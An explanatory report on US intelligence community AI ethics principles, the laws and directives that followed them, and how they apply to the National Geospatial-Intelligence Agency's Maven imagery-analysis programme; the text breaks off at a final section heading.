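# The US intelligence community's AI ethics principles and their use at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

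## The 2020 principles and framework: what they ask of intelligence agencies

The United States intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 government organisations, from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to the intelligence arms of the military services. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them and sets their common policy. In July 2020 ODNI published a brief statement of six ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and a six-page ethics framework of questions for staff who buy, build or use AI. Both documents cover every member organisation, or IC element, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images and provides charts for American ships and aircraft.

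### NGA's two chains of authority

NGA specializes in geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, which uses imagery and other data tied to places on Earth to describe what is there and what is happening. Its customers include policymakers, troops, other intelligence agencies and disaster responders, according to NGA's *About the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency*.

NGA answers to both the Secretary of Defense (now styled the Secretary of War) and the Director of National Intelligence because it serves both soldiers and civilian policymakers. The statute in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* makes it a combat support agency of the Defense Department that also has "significant national missions". The Secretary recommends a candidate for NGA's director to the President. The Director of National Intelligence approves requests for national imagery collection, ranks them and settles conflicts between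 them, unless the President decides otherwise or the two officials agree otherwise. Under a companion provision, OpenJurist's *50 USC 404e*, the Director of National Intelligence also sets the requirements and priorities for the national intelligence that NGA collects.

Congress chose this arrangement in 1996, when it merged the military's mapping agency with imagery units from the CIA and elsewhere. It found that a single agency should carry out its missions under the Secretary of Defense's control and serve national customers under the intelligence director's policies. The Pentagon's charter for the agency, the Department of Defense's *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA)* (2009), likewise states that it should be interpreted consistently with the Director of National Intelligence's policies where they apply.

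Two sets of AI ethics principles therefore apply to NGA, one that the Defense Department adopted in February 2020 and one that ODNI released five months later. When an NGA official speaks of "ethical" or "responsible" AI, a listener cannot tell from the phrase alone which set the official means.

### The six Principles

John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, approved the documents in June 2020 and ODNI released them on 23 July. Data scientists and privacy and civil liberties officers from across the community worked on the questions together, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). The shorter document, ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* (the Principles), commits agencies to the following:

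1. Respect the Law and Act with Integrity. Agencies will use AI in ways that respect human dignity, rights and freedoms, and will comply fully with the law and with policies that protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Transparent and Accountable. They will offer the public and their customers "appropriate transparency" about their AI methods and uses, and will create mechanisms that identify who is responsible for the AI and its outcomes.
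3. Objective and Equitable. They will take active steps to find and reduce bias, as part of their duty to provide objective intelligence.
4. Human-Centered Development and Use. They will temper what the technology suggests with human judgment, above all where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties.
5. Secure and Resilient. They will follow best practices for reliability, security and accuracy, and will build systems that adversaries cannot easily influence.
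6. Informed by Science and Technology. They will work with researchers inside and outside the community and draw on good practice from government and business.

Under the second principle, agencies promise only "appropriate" transparency, "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability by law and policy". Any one of those limits is enough to justify silence, so an agency could disclose nothing about a classified model and still claim to honour the principle. The first principle requires full compliance with the law and has no such qualifier, but agencies were already obliged to comply.

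ODNI also attached a note on legal status. The Principles "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies"; they set out general norms for agencies to follow when they apply those rules. Nobody gains a new power from them, and nobody can cite them to escape an existing duty. (Later laws and directives gave some of their content firmer legal footing.)

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and ODNI's index page for the two documents, *SI Ethics*, now lists both under "Super Intelligence" titles. The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, as the privacy lawyer Dickey wrote in *AI by any other name?*, and some agencies still use the older term, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

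### The Framework's ten headings

The six principles are short and give engineers little practical guidance. ODNI's longer *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) (the Framework) is meant to provide it. The Framework has 57 bulleted entries under ten headings, and many entries contain several questions. ODNI wants technologists, mission staff, lawyers and civil liberties officers to work through them together, alongside their own agency's procedures, and wants agencies to train everyone involved well enough to do so.

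Under the first heading, which covers purpose, staff ask before any AI exists whether they need it at all and whether another method could reach the same goal at lower risk. They also consider how false positives and false negatives would affect the mission and the people being analyzed. Under the second heading, which covers legal obligations, they establish which authorities, agreements or contracts govern the data for training, testing and operation, and whether combining those data with other inputs creates new legal or classification risks. Data that an agency can lawfully hold may still be unlawful to use for a particular model. ODNI gives the example of information under the Privacy Act, which an agency should use only in ways compatible with its original purpose.

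#### Human judgment and assessed risk

The third heading concerns human judgment and accountability. ODNI does not require a person in every decision. It reasons that the community's uses of AI range from basic office tasks to highly sensitive analysis, so the assessed risk should determine where and how much a human takes part. The first question is at what points, "if any", the process requires a human. For a program that sorts invoices, the answer might be none. But where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights, staff must explain how they will ensure that an individual human is involved and accountable.

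Staff also decide when a person should check the results, which might be before analysts use them or before anyone passes them on for another purpose. They name the accountable person, confirm that this person knows about the role, and decide what he or she must know about the AI to judge its reliability. Another question concerns the confirmation bias that a reviewer may introduce, although people usually assume that human review is purely a safeguard.

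Dean Souleles, then ODNI's chief technology adviser, illustrated the division of labour between people and AI with an example close to NGA's daily work. In remarks to reporters published by Federal News Network, he said a computer vision program can count the aircraft on a runway with high confidence, but cannot determine why there are fewer than the day before or what a foreign leader meant by moving them. The Framework contains no risk tiers or worked cases, so two agencies could assess the same tool and place the human at different points in the process.

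#### Undesired bias

Bias, the fourth heading, gets more explanation than any other topic in the document, as AFCEA's *Intelligence Applies Ethics to Artificial Intelligence* observed. The discussion starts from an existing rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to be objective and to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. Yet intelligence agencies deliberately skew their models by selecting data to screen out irrelevant material, concentrate on particular foreign targets and limit what they gather and use about Americans. A model that gave equal attention to everyone would serve the mission badly and intrude more on the people US law protects most.

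ODNI therefore targets only "undesired bias", which it defines as bias that could undermine the validity and reliability of analysis, harm individuals, or affect civil liberties, for example through unwarranted official interference with people's speech, worship, travel or privacy. For example, an agency might deliberately train an image model to find only one country's missile launchers. That narrow focus is acceptable, but if the model misses launchers under snow because all its training images were taken in summer, the bias is undesired.

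Such flaws can enter when staff collect data, label them, choose a model or train its users. The questions cover whether the data represent the setting where the AI will work, how much accuracy the agency would give up to reduce bias, and how much bias it is "willing to accept". Ben Huebner, who then led ODNI's civil liberties, privacy and transparency office, told reporters that a speech transcription tool trained mostly on one region's dialect will be less accurate on another dialect of the same language, and that the analyst who reads the transcript needs to know that. Souleles told reporters that every algorithm and every dataset has bias, according to Defense One's *New Intelligence-Community AI Principles Seek to Make Tools Useful — and Law-Abiding* (2020). On that view, agencies need to know what the bias is and allow for it.

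#### From testing to stewardship

The wording is firmer under the fifth heading, where every system "must" undergo accuracy testing before deployment, in an environment that controls for foreseeable risks. Staff decide what level of performance they require, and if an outside company built the AI, they consider what limits follow from its claim that its methods are proprietary. The sixth heading covers successive builds and versions. Staff consider whether an auditor could tell which version was in use at a given moment and which data it drew on, and whether the developers have allowed for drift, the gradual divergence of real-world data from the training data.

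Documentation, the seventh, includes recording uses the AI was not designed for, so that a later team does not repurpose it blindly. Under the eighth, on transparency, staff decide how to label outputs as AI-generated and how they would answer an intelligence customer who asked "How do you know this?" Huebner treated that question as central. If a Cabinet member asked it, he said, an intelligence briefer could never reply that nobody really knows and that the algorithm produced the answer. Even so, ODNI calls for explainable methods only "to the extent practicable".

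The ninth heading is periodic review, in which staff set how often to recheck the AI and decide how much decline from its original performance they can tolerate. The tenth, stewardship, covers who maintains, monitors, updates and eventually retires the system, which ODNI says must be clear before deployment. In the last entry under stewardship, ODNI asks who receives and who investigates anyone's concern that an AI no longer meets the Framework, and whether those people have authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. ODNI names no official for the job and grants no such authority itself, so an agency could answer "no", though that would reveal a serious gap in its arrangements.

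### How the Defense Department's principles differ

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* sets out the five principles of February 2020, which are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For AI to be responsible, personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI. For it to be equitable, the department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Traceable AI is technology that relevant personnel understand and whose methods and data they can audit. Reliable AI has well-defined uses and is tested throughout its life. AI is governable if the department can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

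The Pentagon's five principles overlap heavily with ODNI's list but differ in emphasis and audience. Federal News Network reported that the intelligence documents drew inspiration from the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's traceability principle is for "relevant personnel", whereas ODNI includes the public among those to whom it owes transparency. The Pentagon makes the ability to switch off a system one of its principles, while ODNI's documents mention it only in that final question about stewardship. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the Pentagon's principles, although Federal News Network described it as terminology from them.

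The Pentagon's principles and the ODNI texts differ most on the use of force. The Pentagon's principles cover combat and other functions, and they build on an ethical framework that includes the law of war. The ODNI texts focus on civil liberties and the objectivity of analysis, and do not discuss military targeting. A "target" in the Framework is a subject of intelligence interest. Defense One described a corresponding difference in purpose. The military may need AI to act faster than a human can, for example to identify incoming fire, while intelligence agencies, in Souleles's account, cannot hand decisions over to it.

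That division of subjects suits an agency whose reports go only to policymakers, but NGA says it also supports targeting. An NGA analyst who works through all ten headings will have asked hard questions about the accuracy of a detection and the rights of Americans. The analyst will not have asked whether a strike that relies on the detection would be lawful or proportionate, unless prompted by the general question about legal restrictions.

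### Reception and criticism

C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) pointed out that it is difficult to verify whether the intelligence community follows the guidance, because it consisted of 17 agencies at the time, each with its own mission. The form of the guidance makes this harder. ODNI states that the Framework is "not a checklist" and that some of its concepts may not apply in every case. Staff can therefore skip a question they consider irrelevant, and an outsider cannot distinguish that from neglect as easily as an auditor could spot a blank item on a checklist.

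Huebner did not dispute the description. He told reporters that the Framework "isn't a checklist" and does not answer every question, but is a tool that gives the community a consistent approach. According to Federal News Network, he said it was general because ODNI had to write for agencies with different missions and legal authorities, while the Defense Department could write for a single department. He said examples from individual agencies and later versions of the Framework would follow. Souleles thought it "too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts" for a technology that was changing so fast.

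On verification, Huebner pointed to the records that the Framework tells staff to keep, which an agency's lawyers, inspector general and privacy officers could use for oversight. These records would help people with security clearances. An inspector general can oversee a model far better after seeing which version produced an output and what its developers knew of its limits. But the records exist only if staff choose to follow a voluntary guide, and the Framework does not require agencies to report to ODNI on whether they did. The public can verify even less. Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* expected accountability to come mostly from internal legal review and classified assessments, with the examples open to public comment drawn largely from private business.

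Civil liberties advocates have called for limits on AI use and enforced safeguards, as well as good records. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Counterterrorism* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit advocacy group, told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, that agencies should not use some technologies, such as facial recognition, for surveillance at all. It argued that any other use of AI must have effectively enforced safeguards in place beforehand. EPIC was addressing counterterrorism AI in general, but its standard is a demanding test for the 2020 documents. The Framework lists many questions to consider before deployment, including whether to use AI at all, but it rules out no technology and sets no penalty for a bad answer.

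## What later laws and directives added to the 2020 documents

The 2020 documents began as voluntary guidance. Congress referred to them in a statute in December 2022, the White House set rules for national security AI in October 2024, and ODNI issued a directive in January 2025 that required adherence to its own ethics guidance. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the 2024 rules, on which parts of the directive depend.

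### The statute

50 U.S.C. 3334m requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on how agencies acquire, develop and use AI, with the declared aim of speeding up adoption. Those policies must be consistent with the Principles and the Framework "or any successor guidance". Congress passed the law as section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 and amended it in December 2023.

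The Director therefore may not issue a policy that contradicts the Principles, but an NGA engineer who skips a question in the Framework does not breach that duty. Congress also did not fix the 2020 wording, so a future Director could replace both documents with weaker ones, and policies would then need to match the replacements.

Other parts of the statute are more specific. Congress gave the Director until 22 December 2024 to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, and required the Director to review the policies every year. It suggested that the guidelines cover when to monitor, retrain or retire a model, how to write performance goals into contracts, what documents an auditor should receive, and when to test a model against deliberate attack. The Framework presents many of these subjects as questions that each agency can answer for itself, such as how much decline in performance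 staff can tolerate. A common minimum would limit how far the agencies' answers could differ.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which the U.S. Congress passed in December 2025, requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, or another officer whom the Director picks, to establish standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks for safety, fairness, transparency, lawfulness and accuracy-related qualities such as performance and efficacy. They must cover three common uses: machine translation, object detection and object recognition. The last two, finding an object in an image and identifying what it is, are central to NGA's work. Congress set no deadline for the standards.

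The same act separately requires the head of each IC element, including NGA's director, to track and evaluate the performance of the AI that the element buys or builds, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. It also requires ODNI to supply model contract terms that reduce dependence on a vendor's proprietary information, a problem the Framework had only asked staff to consider.

Congress limited the testing standards to the intelligence community. They would apply to an NGA model that detects vehicles, but if a military command outside the community acted on a detection, they would not bind that command. Intelligence officials also may not cite the new provisions as authority to make a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

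### The 2024 White House rules

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 24 October 2024 and addressed it to NGA's director, among others. NSM-25 called for a companion document with detailed rules. The White House published that document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024, "the NSM-25 Framework"), the same day. Unlike ODNI's 2020 Framework, the NSM-25 Framework prohibited some uses of AI.

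The NSM-25 Framework regulated three categories of AI use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. NSM-25 described high-impact AI as including systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, for instance to safety, civil liberties or national security. Breaking Defense (2024) reported one example, AI that tracks or identifies a person as a suspected terrorist. The Framework also forbade intelligence reports based solely on AI unless they carried clear labels and sufficient warnings to the reader.

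Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to follow minimum risk management practices. NSM-25 required these to include weighing expected benefits against risks, checking data quality, testing the AI adequately, guarding against unlawful discrimination, training people, maintaining human oversight, and continuing to monitor the AI. Agencies also had to keep an annual inventory of their high-impact uses.

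An agency could waive the practices. The Arms Control Association reported that waivers were annual and that one ground for granting them was that following a practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. Under NSM-25, agencies were to balance safeguards against the need to use AI in critical missions, which left considerable room for judgment. But an official had to make and record a decision to waive a practice, whereas staff using the 2020 Framework could skip a question they considered irrelevant.

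The White House rules also covered military operations, which ODNI's texts do not. The NSM-25 Framework called for accountability within a responsible human chain of command and for adherence to a 2023 US declaration on military AI. It was the first of these later texts to address both NGA's support for intelligence customers and its support for troops.

### Models that other people have trained

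ODNI also issued interim guidance in 2024 on acquiring and using foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on very broad collections of data. These models raise a legal problem that older, narrower models seldom did. Suppose NGA buys a commercial model trained on web pages containing Americans' names, addresses and photographs. Intelligence agencies face restrictions on what they may collect and keep about Americans. If buying the model counts as collecting its training data, those restrictions apply as soon as NGA receives it. Otherwise, they apply only when someone uses the model to obtain information about an American.

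Both sides have reasonable arguments. A trained model is not a searchable file of its training data, and treating it as one could make ordinary commercial models almost unusable for intelligence work. But models can reproduce some of their training data, so an agency that ignored that data could end up holding personal information it had no authority to collect.

In NSM-25, the White House recognised the difficulty but did not resolve it. It told the Defense Department and the intelligence community to review their policies on acquiring, using, retaining, sharing and disposing of models trained on Americans' personal information. Congress had also asked the Director for guidance on models that a third party trains and an agency then modifies.

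### What Intelligence Community Directive 505 requires

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505) on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration and less than a month after the statutory deadline for AI policies. The directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites the statute among its authorities. It governs AI that agencies develop, acquire or use. Most of its provisions are orders, whereas the 2020 Framework uses questions.

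Section D.3.d requires each IC element to develop and apply safeguards for civil liberties and privacy, in consultation with its senior official for those subjects. "At a minimum", the safeguards must include adherence to the community's guidance on AI ethics. ODNI gives the 2020 Framework and Principles, "or successor documents", as examples of that guidance, so an agency that disregards them altogether violates the directive.

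What adherence means in practice is less clear, because the Framework lets staff set some questions aside. An agency could plausibly adhere by considering each question and recording why some are irrelevant. Adherence would be much harder to argue if nobody working on a model had consulted the Framework. The directive does not specify how much evidence is enough and sets no penalty for falling short.

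ICD 505 adds several duties that are easier to check, though most have a qualification.

| Subject | Duty | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Each element assesses the effects of its AI in line with NSM-25, the NSM-25 Framework and guidance from ODNI's civil liberties officer | The White House has since rescinded NSM-25 |
| Audits | Each element keeps its AI auditable, audits it periodically and lets its personnel verify the results | The element audits itself, at intervals the directive does not specify |
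| Model registry | Each element documents and registers every AI model in a central inventory | The duty starts once the community's Chief AI Officer designates a registry, and some sensitive entries may go in separate ones |
| Waivers | An element that waives a minimum risk practice, or renews a waiver, reports it to the community's Chief AI Officer within 3 days | That officer may direct otherwise |
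| Notice to recipients | Recipients of intelligence data learn, for example from a watermark, that AI produced or substantially influenced it | Operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods can prevent notice |
| Accreditation | Officials consult the element's Chief AI Officer when they accredit or authorise a capability that contains AI | This applies when consultation is necessary to ensure compliance |

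Under the directive, each element grants its own waivers. The community's Chief AI Officer learns of them afterwards and makes them available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The directive does not expressly empower either official to overturn a waiver, but ODNI can see whether an agency repeatedly waives the same safeguard. The voluntary Framework provided no such information.

ICD 505 is also firmer than the Framework about human responsibility. Intelligence personnel remain accountable for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings when appropriate. A person need not review every detection in every image, but an analyst who relies on a wrong detection is still accountable for the result.

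The Framework targets "undesired" bias, while ICD 505 mostly uses the term "unintended" bias, which is closer to the Pentagon's wording. The terms overlap but differ, since a designer can intend a bias that later turns out to harm the analysis. The directive narrows that gap by separately banning unlawful discriminatory bias and by leaving bias in analysis to the existing standards for analysts.

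ICD 505 leaves most of the rules for models trained on personal information to others. It allows agencies to train models only on synthetic data or on data they obtain and use lawfully. The community's Chief AI Officer must issue guidance on models whose training data may include information about Americans, and on using AI to analyse such information. If the guidance on analysis appears to conflict with the Attorney General's existing rules, those rules prevail.

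Its treatment of classified data is more definite. If a model has a reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to, its outputs take the highest classification of that data, unless established classification guidance justifies a different marking. The outputs of an NGA model tuned on classified satellite images could therefore be classified by default, even one that describes only an ordinary car park. In this respect ODNI does treat a model as something that may contain its training data.

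Outside verification remains weak. ODNI's civil liberties officer must report on AI oversight at least annually, but the report goes to the Director. The registry is for the intelligence community, and elements keep their own inventories of restricted uses and give them to the Chief AI Officer on request. The directive creates more records for inspectors with clearances than the Framework did, but it does not require that any of them be published.

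### Where the directive stops

ICD 505 has an exemption that matters for NGA, which belongs to a larger department. Under section C.1.c, the directive does not apply to AI that meets all three of the following conditions:

- the parent department makes the AI available;
- the element does not use it for intelligence purposes;
- it is not hosted on intelligence community networks.

Suppose the Pentagon offers a writing assistant on its own network, and NGA's personnel office uses it to draft notices about parking and annual leave. The assistant meets all three conditions, so ICD 505 does not apply. Now suppose the Pentagon also supplies and hosts a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images, and NGA analysts use it to prepare intelligence reports. Because the analysts use the model for intelligence, it fails the second condition and the directive applies.

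The supplier's identity alone therefore doesn't determine whether ICD 505 covers a system, and coverage can change. If NGA moved the writing assistant to an intelligence network, the directive would cover it even if staff still used it to draft parking notices. Calling a tool "a Defense Department system" addresses only one of the three conditions. A system exempt from ICD 505 would still be subject to the Pentagon's own AI principles.

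ICD 505 also mostly exempts free, publicly available AI that an agency uses unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else, although the section on risk management still applies. Tests that help an agency decide whether to buy a product are exempt too, as long as the agency does not otherwise use the product in operations. In its 2025 act, Congress told the Director to apply AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to public models hosted in classified environments. It also ordered standards for the secure computing environments in which agencies test models before acquiring them.

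### The 2025 amendment

ODNI amended ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 2025 to reflect President Trump's orders ending federal diversity programmes. The change was narrow. The original directive gave the intelligence community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility a part in ensuring that AI complied with non-discrimination and accessibility law, and in reducing unintended bias. The amended version removes that official from both tasks.

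The amendment kept the ban on unlawful discriminatory bias and the duty to adhere to the ethics guidance in D.3.d. The legal standard was therefore the same, but one official whose job included watching for breaches was gone. Other officials, including the civil liberties officer, still have to coordinate on bias.

### What remains in force after June 2026

The largest change came on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the NSM-25 Framework, which existed to implement the memorandum. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and argued that it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates.

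The new memorandum keeps some general limits. National security agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, their use of it must respect civil liberties, and agency heads remain accountable. The AI they adopt must also be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. However, the memorandum does not list high-impact uses or set minimum practices for them.

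The civil liberties group EPIC criticised that omission within days in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It argued that the administration had removed concrete protections and given agencies little guidance on how to respect rights. It also objected that parts of the memorandum refer to the privacy and civil liberties of American "citizens", although these protections extend to many noncitizens in the United States.

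In the memorandum, the White House ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It asked for the policy to be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies and to include "implementation and reporting requirements", but it did not require the policy to restore any prohibition or minimum practice. The officials who write the policy can therefore decide how much protection to restore.

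NSPM-11 does not mention ICD 505. That directive is based on the National Security Act, the 2022 statute and an older executive order on intelligence, so the end of NSM-25 does not by itself cancel it. NSPM-11 directs the heads of intelligence agencies to update their policies once the new guidance appears, which implies that existing policies continue until then.

Parts of ODNI's directive, ICD 505, are nonetheless in doubt because they rely on NSM-25, which is no longer in force. The amended text requires impact assessments consistent with NSM-25 and a community-wide risk framework that incorporates its restrictions and minimum practices. An agency could argue that those duties no longer have any content. More probably, the general duties to assess and manage risk survive, but the details taken from NSM-25 lack clear authority. ICD 505 also lets the community's Chief AI Officer add restrictions,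 so ODNI could restore some of the old practices if they were compatible with the new policy.

The 2020 documents have a more secure legal basis than the rules that came after them. They predate NSM-25 and do not depend on it, and the statute still requires the Director's policies to be consistent with them or their successors. The duty in D.3.d to adhere to them does not refer to NSM-25. The testing standards are also statutory, so a presidential memorandum cannot repeal them.

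The September 2026 order on terminology changed none of this. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order defines "super intelligence" as whatever US law already defines as AI, and it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. It also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether to replace the one in the statute. A different definition could change which systems the law covers, but only if Congress adopted it.

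Besides the two 2020 documents, ODNI's index page gives "Super Intelligence" titles to the interim guidance on foundation models and to the NSM-25 Framework. The page lists the Framework even though the White House rescinded the memorandum behind it months earlier, so a listing there is poor evidence that a document is still in force.

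## Maven at NGA and the ethics rules that apply to it

Maven, NGA's best-known AI programme, began outside the agency. The Pentagon's intelligence and security office set up Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts process video (NGA Office of Inspector General, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2026). The software uses computer vision, a form of AI that interprets images, to detect, tag and track objects or people. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the aim was to spare people from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day, because they tire and miss things (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

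The Pentagon later divided the work between NGA, which took the GEOINT parts that analyse imagery and video, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took the rest. NGA OIG dates NGA's operational control to December 2022, while NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* dates the handover to January 2023. On 7 November 2023 NGA's part became a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, defended the choice of his agency in a public discussion transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. He said that NGA had the most data and that he believed in tackling the hardest problem first.

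### Two systems called Maven

NGA Maven finds and identifies objects in images. The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of military data on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends available weapons. NGA Maven's detections also feed other software. Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that by May 2025 NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 military tools.

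Officials do not always distinguish between the two. When the Council's moderator asked what Maven was, Whitworth called it a graphical user interface "and ultimately a decision process", which better describes the Maven Smart System. Some of his remarks about ethics also cover both.

Until recently, it was also unclear who ran the Maven Smart System. Breaking Defense described it as a CDAO system in August 2025, but NGA evidently still had responsibilities for it. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered NGA to transfer the system's administration, oversight and support to a CDAO program office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). He also told the Pentagon's research and engineering office, CDAO's parent since August 2025, to replace NGA as the system's authorizing official,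 who decides whether the security risk of operating it is acceptable. Feinberg wanted the Maven Smart System to become a program of record in its own right by the end of September.

The instructions that DefenseScoop quoted from the memo refer only to the Maven Smart System. GovConWire, however, reported that the memo moved oversight of "the Maven program" from NGA within 30 days, which would suggest that NGA lost Maven altogether. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven came out that spring, thought "in theory" nothing would change for NGA's Maven, though she intended to check. NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer them.

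The later evidence mostly supports Manson's reading. CDAO lists the Maven Smart System among its own programmes. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley's office was still promoting it in September as a replacement for what the Pentagon's AI chief called "six, eight, ten" other systems. Most likely, CDAO now runs the Maven Smart System and NGA still runs NGA Maven.

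ODNI's ethics documents cover NGA Maven because an IC element develops it and uses it for intelligence. They do not bind a military command outside the IC that uses the Maven Smart System. An NGA analyst who used that system for intelligence would still come under ICD 505, because the directive's exemption depends partly on how an agency uses the AI.

### From an image to a decision

Before a model can find armoured vehicles hidden in a forest, experienced analysts must label objects in older satellite images so that it can learn to recognise them. Whitworth contrasted finding such objects with airport face recognition, where a willing traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view. NGA may be looking for something that fills two hundred-thousandths of one per cent, a figure he deliberately left imprecise. Two of the Framework's questions apply at the training stage: whether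 the images represent the places where the model will work, and what harm its false positives and false negatives could do.

NGA then runs the model on the new photograph, a step called inference. The model marks a patch of forest as a probable vehicle, and this mark is called a detection. Whitworth said NGA gets millions of detections a day. If one per cent of a million were wrong, analysts would face 10,000 false alarms. Missed vehicles are harder to count, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look for them. NGA says it aims for accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but its web page on GEOINT AI gives no error rates. Under the Framework, staff should decide at this step what performance they require and record which version of the model produced the result.

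An NGA analyst may then use the detection to find the image, or the detection may go into another tool. Stanley demonstrated the second route in March 2026. In the Maven Smart System, a user turned an object on the screen into a detection and moved it into a workflow with a few clicks. The software then proposed courses of action, including the best asset for attacking the target, and the user chose one. The Framework's questions about when a person checks the output, who is accountable and whether the reviewer has confirmation bias would apply here. NGA can answer them for its own analysts, but not for a commander's staff.

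Speed makes human review harder. Whitworth said a team of 20 at Fort Bragg had used both Mavens to match or exceed the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. He also said Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand good decisions in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If 20 people split those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. That might be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it leaves little time to question a plausible one. A thousand decisions an hour is a goal, however, and Whitworth did not say the Fort Bragg team worked at that rate.

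The last step is positive identification, the judgment that the object is what the attacker believes it to be. Whitworth said that the President, the Secretary of Defense and the commanders they authorize to engage targets are responsible for ensuring it. NGA's role is to tell them how confident it is. The commander must then decide whether an attack would be lawful, which the Framework does not address.

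### What NGA's leaders have said about ethics

That gap may explain why Whitworth talked mainly about the law of armed conflict. He told the Council that everyone who touches the code learns four principles of that law: humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. He emphasized distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians. The award coin he gave staff read "Vanguard of Distinction". He also said NGA makes more positive identification calls than almost any other US agency.

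Whitworth attributed this training to "the executive order the president put out" and to NGA's own intuition, but did not specify which order. According to NGA's web page, the course will be consistent with "national guidance" and will build collateral damage mitigation and the Law of Armed Conflict into its use of AI. "National guidance" could include ODNI's documents, but it could equally mean a presidential order or Pentagon policy. At the 2025 symposium, Whitworth said NGA had drawn on "our legal and ethical AI standards" to accredit models, including one that NGA Maven uses. These statements refer either to guidance other than ODNI's or to guidance described too vaguely to identify.

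Other remarks match the ODNI documents in substance but not in wording. Whitworth told the Council that "accountability is still with a human" and called both Mavens aids to decision-making rather than decision-makers. The Framework addresses accountability under its heading on human judgment, but so does the Pentagon's principle that personnel remain responsible for AI. He also urged "AI humility". Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him as saying that in targeting, warning and navigation safety, the model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check".

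One of Whitworth's goals for 2025 was a standard government framework for evaluating risk in AI models, according to Albon (2025) in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*. ODNI's Framework was almost five years old by then, but it has no common scale of risk, so he may have wanted something more exact.

None of these statements mentions the Principles or the Framework. Whitworth could have mentioned them at the Council, when the moderator asked whether contractors must follow the same national security memoranda as the government. He replied that a person still decides whether a product is acceptable, and that standards "absolutely" apply. When asked about rules for AI in intelligence, he referred to the older rules of intelligence oversight and said, "We don't spy on Americans, period".

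The silence about ODNI's documents does not prove that NGA ignores them. Whitworth was mostly explaining targeting to the public, and the law of war is more relevant to targeting and more familiar. But his statements are also not evidence that Maven's developers worked through the Framework. Internal records of their answers to its questions would be evidence that they did.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

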